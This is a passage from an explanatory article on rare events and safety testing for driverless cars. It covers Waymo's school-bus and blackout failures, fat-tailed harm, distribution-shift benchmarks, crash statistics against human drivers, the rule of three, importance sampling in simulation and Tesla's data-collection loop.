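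The heavy-tail argument does not explain Waymo's repeated recalls very well. School buses, closed lanes and police officers are a few known kinds of situation, and the cars kept failing on them after the company had made corrections. Koopman treats this as a separate problem, in which training on an edge case may not fix it. Koopman suspects that end-to-end learning is the cause but calls this speculation. Waymo attributed one group of passes to a conflict between two rules, so end-to-end learning is at most part of the explanation.

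### Which remedies fit which kind

For a foreseen event, engineers can write down what the car must do and test whether it does it. Closed courses and simulators suit this kind of testing, but Koopman warns in his slides that both test only what somebody has thought of. Engineers can also collect more examples, add a rule, or use outside information such as a list of planned road closures.

If the car still fails the test, the company can remove the situation from its operational design domain, the roads and conditions in which the system is meant to work. Koopman argued that Waymo should have done this with stopped school buses. Its cars could have avoided bus routes at school hours, or treated every stopped school bus as loading children, whatever its lights showed. Neither measure depends on reading the signals correctly, though Waymo would have lost some rides or time.

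Engineers can't write a specific test for an event they haven't foreseen, so they need protections that don't depend on knowing its cause. Before release, they can test a self-driving car on public roads and simulate unusual combinations of conditions to expose failures they hadn't imagined. After release, the car can slow down and leave more room when its predictions are uncertain. A later section covers how it might detect unfamiliar inputs. Koopman regards remote assistance as essential for unforeseen events but notes that it helps only if the car can detect that it needs help.

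A second, independent safety system can help with both foreseen and unforeseen events. The Volvo that Uber had modified came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving because Volvo's radar and Uber's might have interfered with each other. When Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, later recreated the crash with a standard car of the same model, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it, according to the NTSB. Volvo's system did not rely on Uber's software to predict where the woman was going, but it was built to detect pedestrians and cyclists, so it would not have handled every surprise.

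Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a poor defence against a foreseen event such as a stopped school bus, because the bus, the lights and the children may all look familiar. Adding more required tests doesn't protect against a hazard that none of them covers. Once an unforeseen event has happened, though, engineers can add a test for it. Koopman wants companies to do so the first time they see such an event, without waiting for an embarrassing news story.

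## What makes a distribution shift mild or wild?

Engineers can foresee an event and still misjudge how much harm it can do. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, who studied price changes in financial markets, distinguished mild randomness, in which no single event matters much to the total, from wild randomness, in which a few events dominate it. He explained the idea to general readers in a 2004 book with Richard Hudson. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues used the words "mild" and "wild", with different meanings, for tests of machine-learning models.

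### Weight and wealth

In *A focus on the exceptions that prove the rule*, a 2006 Financial Times article, Mandelbrot and Taleb ask the reader to imagine 1,000 people picked at random. Weight is mild because if the heaviest person anyone can think of joined them, at 300 kg, that person would make up only about half a percent of the group's weight. Wealth is wild because if Bill Gates joined them, with a fortune they put at close to $80 billion, he would hold about 99.9% of the group's wealth.

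Taleb calls the two domains Mediocristan and Extremistan. His *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) distinguishes them by how an extreme total is likely to arise. Two people whose heights add up to 4.1 metres are probably each about 2.05 metres tall, but if two people own $36 million between them, one of them probably owns nearly all of it.

The standard formula for wild quantities is a power law:

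P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

Here m is the smallest possible size, and P(X > x), the chance that an event is larger than x, is proportional to x^(−α). Doubling x divides that chance by 2^α, however large x already is. Mandelbrot and Taleb illustrate α = 2 with the odds of meeting a rich person in Europe: 1 in 250 for wealth above 2 million, 1 in 1,000 above 4 million, and 1 in 4,000 above 8 million. With a bell curve, the chance falls much faster, from 1 in 740 at three standard deviations above the average to about 1 in a billion at six.

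A power law has a finite mean only if α is greater than 1 and a finite variance only if α is greater than 2, as *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) states. Without a finite mean, the average of a growing record never settles. If the mean is finite but the variance is not, the average eventually settles, but the usual margins of error are meaningless. In Mandelbrot's strict classification, only power laws without a finite variance are wild. A power law with α = 3 falls between mild and wild, although its totals behave much more like those of a mild quantity.

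### Why past averages mislead

Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, give a formula for how concentrated a power law is. The largest fraction q of events makes up this share of the total:

share = q^((α − 1)/α)

For the largest 1% of events, q is 0.01. With α = 3, their share of the total is 0.01^0.667, or about 5%. With α = 1.16, which matches the popular rule that 20% of people own 80% of the wealth, their share is 0.01^0.138, or about 53%.

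Suppose a company has recorded 100 accidents and wants to know the average loss. There is a 37% chance that none of them is among the largest 1% of all accidents. The table shows how much this affects the estimate of the average.

| | α = 3 | α = 1.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all losses from the largest 1% of accidents | 5% | 53% |
| Share from the largest 0.1% | 1% | 39% |
| Expected average if the record contains none of the largest 1% | 96% of the true average | 48% of the true average |
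| Growth of the typical largest loss when the record becomes ten times as long | 2.2 times | 7.3 times |

With α = 3, the company's estimate is slightly low. With α = 1.16, it is less than half the true figure, and the record lacks the accidents that would correct it. The worst loss so far is also a poor guide to the worst loss to come. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* gives the example of engineers who build a levee for the highest flood on record, forgetting that this flood exceeded every earlier one when it came.

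A longer record helps, but slowly. According to *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018), estimating the mean of a power law with α = 3 takes 543 observations to match the reliability of 30 from a bell curve. When α is about 1.14, it takes more than a billion times as many observations as for the bell curve, which is more than any accident record contains.

Wild quantities also tend to look milder in data than they are. Taleb and Douady simulated a distribution with α = 1.1, in which the largest 1% of values account for 66% of the total. The average share they found was only 41% in samples of 1,000 and still only 61% in samples of 100 million.

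Taleb recommends estimating α from the whole record and then calculating the mean as mα/(α − 1). This is better than averaging the losses directly because medium-sized events carry information about large ones that have not happened yet. But when α is near 1, a small change in α changes the mean a lot, from 7.25m at α = 1.16 to 11m at α = 1.10. The method also assumes that the same power law continues beyond the largest event on record, where there are no data to check it.

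A single enormous loss can show that a quantity is not mild. Engineers cannot conclude that harm is mild just because they have gone a long time without such a loss. They need some other reason, such as a physical limit on how bad one event can be.

### How the words moved to benchmarks

Citing Mandelbrot and Hudson, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that benchmarks focus on "wild" distribution shifts, which they describe as shifts that cause large drops in accuracy. Mandelbrot's terms describe the size of consequences, but Hendrycks and colleagues use them to describe how far inputs have moved from those a model can handle, measured by the drop in accuracy.

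The size of a distribution shift doesn't indicate how much harm it will cause, or vice versa. A program that sorts holiday photographs may fail on almost every cartoon without hurting anyone, while a driving system may kill someone by failing in a scene that closely resembles its training data.

Accuracy cannot show wild consequences because it counts every mistake equally. In a test of 10,000 images, one mistake changes the score by 0.01 percentage points, whether the model has confused two breeds of dog or missed a child in the road. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* makes a similar argument about forecasters. The scores that measure the accuracy of their probabilities are bounded, so they vary mildly even when the money at stake varies wildly.

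Under the 2021 definition, whether a shift is mild or wild also depends on the model. A shift that was wild for an old model can be mild for a new one trained on more varied data, even though the test images are the same.

Both meanings of "wild" are useful if each has its own noun. A **wild shift** is a change in inputs that makes a model's performance drop sharply. **Wild harm** is harm whose total depends mostly on a few events. Mild and wild shifts can each occur with either mild or wild harm.

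| | Mild harm | Wild harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Mild shift** | Light rain on a familiar street | A familiar situation that makes a whole fleet fail at once |
| **Wild shift** | One car meets an object unlike anything in its training data | Linked trading systems meet a market unlike any they have handled |

### What tests of shifted images found

The best-known benchmarks start from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. *PIDformer* (2024) explains that ImageNet-C, from 2019, adds 15 kinds of artificial corruption at five levels of severity. These corruptions include blur, noise and simulated weather. ImageNet-R is further from ordinary photographs, with 30,000 artistic renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories. WILDS, from 2021, collects shifts that occur in real applications, such as tissue scans from a hospital that supplied no training data. Hendrycks and colleagues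 listed these three as existing benchmarks and asked for more extreme ones.

In their 2021 review, Drenkow and colleagues reported that networks of the time were often as much as 30% to 40% less accurate on degraded images, such as blurred or noisy ones, than on clean ones. These shifts were wild by the definition based on accuracy, although a person would barely notice some of the changes.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues asked whether resistance to artificial corruption carries over to shifts in unmodified photographs. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. One test used ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers had collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. People do about equally well on the old and new sets, but every standard model did worse on the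 new one.

The size of each standard model's drop was predictable from its accuracy on the old set. When the researchers plotted old accuracy against new on a stretched scale, the points lay almost exactly on one line (r² = 1.00). The fit was nearly as good (r² = 0.95) for ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes. *Accuracy on the line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), cited in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), reported a strong correlation of the same kind.

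A model can therefore score better after a shift simply because it is better at everything. Taori and colleagues separated this from real robustness with a measure they called effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy after the shift − accuracy that the line predicts

One imaginary model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% after a shift, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still slightly more accurate, but it lost 14 points while the first lost 5. If the line fitted to other models' accuracy before and after the shift predicts 79% for a model that starts at 90%, the second model's effective robustness is −3 points.

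Most robustness techniques had little or no effect on the natural shifts by this measure. Only larger and more varied training data helped with several shifts, and the gains were small. Models trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above the line on one measure, while another network trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below it.

Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a standard network, ResNet-50, had misclassified them, did not follow the linear trend. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance, and accuracy rose rapidly among models better than ResNet-50. The choice of images explains part of this pattern. A company that tests a new driving system only on its predecessor's failures could see the same kind of jump and overestimate its progress.

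For rare events, the line is only partly reassuring. It suggests that improving ordinary accuracy also improves accuracy after a shift, but a gap between the two remains. And because the line describes average accuracy, a model could lie exactly on it and still fail on every picture of a stop arm.

### Where the benchmarks stand now

These early results are now mainly of historical interest because developers now train on different data. Before fine-tuning, CLIP was only about three percentage points less accurate on shifted images than on ImageNet, a much smaller drop than was usual for networks in 2020.

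Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that such gains may not show better generalisation. Web collections such as LAION already contain blurred, noisy and compressed images, so these corruptions are no longer out-of-distribution for models trained on such collections. They designed six distortions that rarely occur online. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of smaller photographs, and another reduces it to bent vertical lines.

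Fifty-eight vision models, as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were tested on pictures from 16 broad categories. Scores on ImageNet-C had levelled off, but the models scored much lower on the new images, and their scores varied widely. Nineteen people took a similar test in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to view each picture. The best models matched or beat the best human participants, whereas people had done better in earlier comparisons. The images were difficult for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which their developers have since replaced.

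Blur and noise are mild shifts for today's large models, so researchers have to invent strange images to produce wild shifts. Those images are useful for comparing models but have little in common with what a car encounters on the road. A camera can capture a sharp image of a school bus with its stop arm out, and the test for a driving system is whether the car stays stopped.

Out-of-distribution images also differ from images that are merely difficult. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for large vision-language models, compares the pattern of failures on the two. In 1,000 random draws of difficult images, the pattern correlated above 0.9 with that of a reference set of difficult images. For out-of-distribution images, the correlation with the difficult ones was −0.65. Developers therefore can't assume that training a model on difficult examples prepares it for unfamiliar ones.

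Success on one shift may not predict success on another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) investigates this in language models by measuring whether results on different shifts rise together. Models that do better on familiar data also tend to do better on unfamiliar data, so the paper first removes that effect. Otherwise, results on two shifts could rise together mostly because both reflect general ability.

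A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it recognises unfamiliar inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 image models and found that detection of unfamiliar images improved with ImageNet accuracy up to about 76%, then declined very slightly as accuracy rose further.

### Is the harm from driving mild or wild?

The randomness in harm from human drivers is mostly mild. Mandelbrot and Taleb use car insurance as an example, because no single accident noticeably affects an insurer's annual income. A crash can kill only the people in and around the vehicles. Drivers also make most of their mistakes independently, so thousands of others rarely repeat one driver's mistake at the same time.

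The first of these limits still holds for driverless cars, but the second is weaker. Suppose a fleet has 4,000 cars, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of stalling in traffic on any given day. The fleet then averages four stalls a day. If the stalls are independent, a day with 20 or more should occur about once in 100 million days. If they all have one common cause, the average is still four a day, but all 4,000 cars stall on one day in 1,000 and none stall on the other 999.

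Real fleets are somewhere in between. Cars with the same software make the same mistake at the same time only if they meet the same situation at once. School buses stop at different places and times, so Waymo's illegal passes of them were spread over months. A power cut, an earthquake or a failure of the mobile network could affect every car in a city within minutes.

The total harm has an upper limit, so it cannot follow a power law indefinitely. But the limit rises with the size of the fleet, and it does not protect the company if it is far above the harm the company has prepared for.

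### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that the outage affected up to 130,000 customers. Videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

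Waymo had foreseen dark traffic signals. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the outage, explains that the company's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but that a car sometimes requests confirmation before it proceeds. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and it said they had worked in smaller outages. This time so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some responses came late, and the delays added to congestion on streets that were already overloaded.

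This can happen suddenly. Suppose 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 40 a minute. At 35 requests a minute, most cars get a prompt answer. At 60, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the last will wait another five minutes. These numbers are invented because Waymo's account doesn't give the number of requests or staff. But any system with a fixed capacity has a similar threshold, and tests at lower loads give little warning of what happens once demand exceeds it.

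Waymo said that its cars "successfully traversed more than 7,000 dark signals" that day. Only hundreds of signals were disabled, so this must be a count of crossings, including repeated crossings of the same junctions. It shows that the basic rule usually worked, but a success rate can't be calculated from it because the company did not report how many cars stalled or how long they waited. The claim that nearly a third of the city lost power fits the figure of 130,000 customers if San Francisco has about 400,000 electricity accounts, which is plausible for a city of roughly 800,000 people.

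Some robotaxis also blocked others, according to a commentator at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society. To clear such a jam, staff might have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the assistants treat each car as independent.

In the terms used here, this was a mild shift, because the software could usually handle each junction. The harm was concentrated because hundreds of junctions went dark at once and the cars relied on the same staff. A test of one car at one dark signal would probably have gone well.

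The harm Waymo describes is congestion, which is much less serious than a series of crashes, although stalled cars can also delay ambulances and fire engines. One power cut is too little evidence to estimate α or say how bad the next one could be, but it shows that the failures of a fleet are not independent.

During the outage, Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves. It then began sending every car information about regional outages so that the cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce requests when they are most likely to overwhelm staff, but it also removes some human checks during a citywide emergency, when police officers may be directing traffic by hand, a situation that later led to a Waymo recall.

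### The Flash Crash

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, trading systems caught in a feedback loop "wiped away a trillion dollars of stock value", according to Hendrycks and colleagues.

The figure is about right for the lowest point. The Dow Jones index started the day near 10,900 and swung by about 1,000 points, or 9%. US shares were worth roughly $15 trillion at the time, so a fall of that size across the market would be about $1.4 trillion, though part of the decline came before the sudden plunge. But "wiped away" is misleading, because prices recovered most of the loss the same afternoon.

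Feedback made the crash worse than separate mistakes would have been. When one system sold, the price fell, and the lower price led other systems to sell. San Francisco had a weaker version of this loop, in which a stalled car obstructed the cars behind it. Hendrycks and colleagues expected future systems to be more closely connected, with more feedback loops and more extreme events. If they are right, cars that share roads, staff and software will need to be tested as a fleet as well as individually.

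Mild and wild harm also call for different precautions. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* compares an ordinary plane crash with an imaginary one that would kill everybody who had ever flown. The sensible aim with ordinary crashes is to make them rarer, while with the imaginary one it is to limit the damage if it happens. A robotaxi company needs both precautions. It can make each car less likely to stall, keep spare assistants, give the cars a safe way to leave the road without help, and stop sending out more cars when requests start to pile up.

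It can also install each software update on a few cars first. This limits the harm only if somebody notices a fault before the update reaches the others. Waymo found the school-bus fault only after the update that caused it had reached most of the fleet.

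## How can failures be measured when the events hardly ever occur?

A company that tries an update on a few cars first may see no failures for weeks. It can then use the rule of three to quickly estimate how high the failure rate could still be. If an event has not happened in n miles, its true rate is probably below 3/n per mile.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a car has the same small chance F of failing on every mile. The chance that it drives n miles without failing is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−Fn). The higher F is, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

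e^(−Fn) = 0.05

Fn = ln 20 ≈ 3

F ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate per mile were above 3/n, the chance of driving n miles without a failure would be less than one in 20. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to road deaths. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) is about 275 million. Driverless cars would therefore need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

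That is a minimum, because a single death would end the clean record. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that the cars would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting a death rate 20% lower than the human rate, and 215 billion miles to detect one 5% lower. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

The rule assumes that F stays the same, but a software update can change it, as Waymo's August 2025 update did for school buses. The rule also ignores everything else known about the car. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that nobody would build such a vehicle without precautions that give some confidence beforehand. A better calculation would measure how much the miles driven add to that confidence. The message concedes that strong claims are still hard to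 prove this way, because the result depends heavily on the initial confidence.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly RAND's minimum. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result. Injuries are much more common, so the same mileage is enough to give significant results for them.

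The table compares the number of crashes Waymo had, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The ranges cover only chance variation in Waymo's count, with the human rate taken as exact.

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
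| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

Chance cannot explain reductions this large, and they have lasted as the fleet has grown. Waymo reported similar figures from a peer-reviewed paper covering its first 56.7 million miles, with 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. The improvement is greatest in single-vehicle crashes, with 2 injury crashes against an expected 72, and almost as great in vehicle-to-vehicle collisions at intersections, with 15 against 404. It is smallest in rear-end crashes, with 88 against 169.

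The ranges do not cover errors in the human figures, which are harder to estimate. Many drivers never report minor crashes, but Waymo has to. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. It also weights the human rate toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

### What outside researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, used a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. They answered yes or maybe for only 22% of the crashes.

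An independent team, using its own judgement of which crashes to count, also found a large reduction. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The study is less informative about rarer crashes. It counted one Waymo crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. The cyclist crash rate was 19% above the human rate, but the uncertainty range runs from 62% below the human rate to more than three times that rate. Waymo had no fatal crashes in those 50 million miles. At the human rate in the same areas, it would have had about 1.1. Drivers no better than average would have had no fatal crashes over that distance about a third of the time.

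The two sources differ most over San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes raises the human rate by a factor of only about 1.5, so most of the fivefold gap must have other causes. One is probably that Waymo gives more weight to busy streets, whereas the IIHS averaged over the whole urban area. Waymo's margin in the city therefore depends heavily on the benchmark. It has 90% fewer injury crashes by its own benchmark and about 76% fewer by the IIHS figures. For police-reportable crashes of every severity, the IIHS figures give a reduction of only 35%.

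Empty cars also complicate the injury counts. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside to be hurt, and nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags open whether or not the car is occupied. The second point is persuasive, since airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes.

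Teoh and colleagues add that crashing less often than humans does not make a car "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. They could test only Waymo because no other company publishes enough mileage data. Both comparisons leave out freeways, where Waymo's cars kept driving into closed lanes.

### How a low crash rate can hide a repeated failure

Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus 50 times per million miles and drives past it illegally one time in five. That makes 10 illegal passes per million miles. If one illegal pass in 1,000 injures somebody, these passes add 0.01 injury crashes per million miles.

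Waymo's overall rate is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82.2% below the human benchmark of 3.77. An extra 0.01 injury crashes per million miles would shrink that reduction to 82.0%. If the car passed every bus it met instead of stopping, it would still have 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But a fleet driving two million miles a week would pass 20 buses a week, or 100 if it never stopped for them.

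These inputs are invented, but the result does not depend much on them, because a rare situation contributes little to an overall rate. Most illegal passes also hurt nobody, so they never enter the crash record.

Engineers therefore need a failure rate per encounter, and the rule of three works for encounters as well as for miles. After 1,000 stopped buses without an error, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 1,000. To show that a car fails less than once in 10,000 encounters, a company needs 30,000 error-free encounters. At 100 a week, the imaginary fleet would take almost six years, and strictly the count should restart whenever an update affects how the cars respond to buses.

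### Making rare events common in simulation

A simulator can produce encounters on demand, but if engineers only copy ordinary traffic, rare events will be as scarce as they are on the road. To estimate the rate of a one-in-a-million event to within about 10%, they need about 100 occurrences, which takes roughly 100 million simulated trips.

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) estimates the probability that a measure of safety falls below a chosen threshold in normal traffic. It takes this approach because, it argues, engineers cannot prove that a car is "correct" in every situation when they cannot define the word. For example, a car might run a red light to escape an out-of-control lorry behind it, and whether that is correct depends on whom it endangers.

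Importance sampling makes that estimate affordable. Engineers make dangerous situations more common in the simulator than in reality and then correct for having done so:

crash probability ≈ (1/N) × Σ c(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

N is the number of simulated trips. For each trip xᵢ, c is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't, P is the trip's probability in real traffic, and Q is its probability in the simulator. The ratio P/Q is the trip's weight, which is below 1 when the trip is more likely in the simulator than in real traffic.

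Suppose that the vehicle ahead brakes violently on one trip in 10,000, and that the car under test crashes in a tenth of those cases and in no others. The true crash probability is one in 100,000. Engineers set the simulator so that violent braking happens on half of all trips, and run 1,000:

1. About 500 trips include violent braking, and the car crashes in about 50 of them.
2. Each of those crashes gets a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002.
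3. The estimate is 50 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000.

Ordinary simulation would need about five million trips to produce 50 crashes, so this method is 5,000 times as fast.

However, the estimate is only as accurate as P. If drivers brake violently twice as often as the engineers assumed, the true crash probability is twice the estimate. If the simulator never produces a particular hazard, the estimate leaves out the crashes that hazard causes, and reweighting cannot correct this.

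Complicated traffic can also make the estimate unreliable, because a trip's weight is the product of a ratio for every random choice in it, such as whether each nearby driver brakes or changes lane. With 30 choices whose ratios are each either ½ or 2, the largest possible weight is about 10¹⁸ times the smallest. A handful of trips can then account for almost all of the estimate. According to *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022), this is why most of these methods handled only short scenes with a few other vehicles.

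Some tools search for failures without estimating how often they occur. In *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to repaint the surroundings of a photographed vehicle with fog, glare or snow, leaving the vehicle itself unchanged. They steered the generator towards images that would confuse an object detector, and the detector made mistakes on 6.58% of them. Engineers can study those mistakes, but the percentage is not a failure rate for real roads, because the images were designed to confuse the detector and nobody knows how often such scenes occur.

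### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng named this difficulty the "curse of rarity". Events that matter for safety are so rare that most available data contain little information about them, and the amount of data needed grows dramatically as the events become rarer. They distinguish this from the older "curse of dimensionality", in which the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables, though driving is subject to both.

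Their argument applies to training as well as testing. A network learns from the average of the adjustments computed from its training examples. Suppose the adjustments from ordinary examples cancel out, so they contribute nothing to safety on average, but each one still adds noise. Setting those adjustments to zero would leave the expected average unchanged and make it less noisy. If critical events make up a share ρ of the data, and critical and ordinary examples are equally noisy, the variance with all the data is at least 1/ρ times the variance with the ordinary adjustments set to zero. If one event in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times higher.

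The equal-noise condition is most plausible early in training, when the network's values are still close to random. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's later argument is similar in that the common examples also drown out the rare ones.

The obvious remedy, using only the critical events, requires somebody to identify them. Liu and Feng point out that the network needs near misses in which the car did the right thing, as well as crashes. Even a recording of a crash may begin with uneventful driving. Their paper also describes driverless cars as significantly less safe than human drivers, a claim that Waymo's record has since made outdated.

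### Comparing a path with a recording

Engineers can also test a planner on recordings of rare situations. The usual score in such an open-loop test is average displacement error, the mean distance between the planned and recorded paths over the next few seconds. It is easy to calculate, but it misleads in at least two ways.

One problem with open-loop tests is that the planner's decisions don't affect what happens next. In the earlier example of a 30-second stop behind a school bus, if the planner has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding to go on each of the 300 frames, it is right 99% of the time in an open-loop test, because the recording keeps the car behind the bus after every mistake. In a closed-loop test, where the car follows the planner's decisions, the chance of waiting for the full 30 seconds is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Real errors on neighbouring frames are not independent, so the gap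 would be smaller, but a car that usually leaves too early could still get an excellent open-loop score.

Like the training loss described earlier, the score measures how far a response is from the recorded one, not how dangerous it is. Rare scenes often have several acceptable responses, such as braking or steering around an obstacle, but the recording shows only one.

Xu and colleagues at Waymo built WOD-E2E partly to address this second problem. The dataset contains 4,021 20-second segments, showing scenes that make up less than 0.03% of Waymo's driving. The team found the scenes using hand-written rules and a model that interprets images and text, then sorted them into 11 groups. To check that the scenes were unusual, they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the rarity of scenes from several datasets, and it rated those in WOD-E2E clearly rarer. Because these ratings come from a language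 model rather than a count of events, they support the 0.03% figure but don't measure how often the scenes occur.

For a critical moment in a scene, trained raters score three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10, and at least one path must score above 6. A planner earns a high Rater Feedback Score if its path is close to one the raters rated highly, even if the recorded car took a different path.

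In a 2026 study, Sun and colleagues found that leading planners often added dangers absent from the recorded path. The researchers tested both scores on 151 of these scenes. Annotators compared each planned path with the recorded one, using a list of 32 dangers from California's driver handbook.

| Planner | Average error over 5 seconds | Scenes with an added danger | Scenes with an added collision danger |
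|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% | 17% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% | 16% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% | 9% |

The planner closest to the recordings added dangers most often. The last column helps correct the one before it, because the full list includes poor-quality driving as well as threats of a crash. With only 151 scenes, the difference between VMA and RAP in the third column could easily be due to chance.

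The human ratings did not solve the problem, since 40% of the paths with the highest rater scores still added a danger. In one scene, the recorded car gives way to a cyclist but the planner does not. The planner still gets a perfect 10 because the path the raters scored highest does not give way either. Three ratings cannot cover everything a planner might do, and the score still measures only how close the planner's path is to a good one.

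Sun and colleagues also argue that their labels better identify scenes that are difficult for every planner. Of the scenes they flagged for the planner RAP, 73% were also flagged for the planner Poutine, while the worst tenth of scenes by rater score overlapped by only 25%. This comparison favours their method because their labels flag roughly half of all scenes, rather than a tenth. Selecting half of the scenes by rater score raises the overlap to 70%.

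Closed-loop tests deal with the car that leaves too early, but they depend on the simulator. Engineers have to reconstruct the road, the signals and the other road users, which is hardest in the unusual scenes that matter here. Simulated drivers may also make way too readily. Sun and colleagues describe a planner that accelerates when it should give way and avoids a collision only because of how the simulated traffic behaves. Many simulators check for just a few kinds of mistake, such as collisions and leaving the road, so they could give a perfect score to a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

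## Does selecting or generating rare examples help?

Engineers who know about a rare failure can search for more recordings of the same situation or generate artificial ones. Both methods give the network more examples of that situation to train on than ordinary driving would. Researchers have measured clear improvements from both, but almost entirely in simulators.

### Tesla's collection loop

Karpathy described Tesla's method for collecting rare examples in talks in 2020 and 2021. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* explains how it worked for signs hidden by leaves, and Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR '21* describes the full cycle:

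1. Engineers notice a failure, in this case the flickering boxes around half-covered signs.
2. They write a trigger, a program that runs in customers' cars and picks out moments to send back. For hidden signs, they used a detector that they had trained on examples already in the dataset.
3. Cars across the fleet send back matching images or clips.
4. Human annotators label them, with help from radar and from neural networks too large to run in a car.
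5. Engineers add the new examples to the training data, turn the network's mistakes into tests, and retrain it.
6. The new network runs silently in customers' cars, where it makes predictions but controls nothing. The engineers study those predictions, adjust the triggers and start again.

A trigger can be useful even if most of the clips it selects are false alarms. Suppose hidden stop signs appear in one clip in 10,000, and the trigger catches half of them but also wrongly selects one in 1,000 of the other clips. From 100 million clips, it returns about 5,000 hidden signs and 100,000 false alarms. About 5% of the clips that annotators receive then contain a hidden sign, which is almost 500 times the share in ordinary driving.

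The half of the signs that the trigger misses is a bigger problem because it is not a random sample. A detector trained on known examples tends to find signs that look like them. Flickering reveals only signs that the network detects some of the time, so it misses those that the network never detects. Repeating the cycle helps because each round gives the next detector more varied examples.

By the 2021 talk, Tesla had 221 hand-written triggers and had gone through the cycle seven times for a new camera-only version of its software. The resulting 1.5-petabyte dataset contained a million 10-second videos with six billion labelled objects. That is about 2,800 hours of driving, less than 1% of the amount in Waymo's scaling study, so Tesla was relying on selection more than on volume. Neither summary gives how often the software missed hidden signs before and after the extra training.

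### What Tesla has reported since

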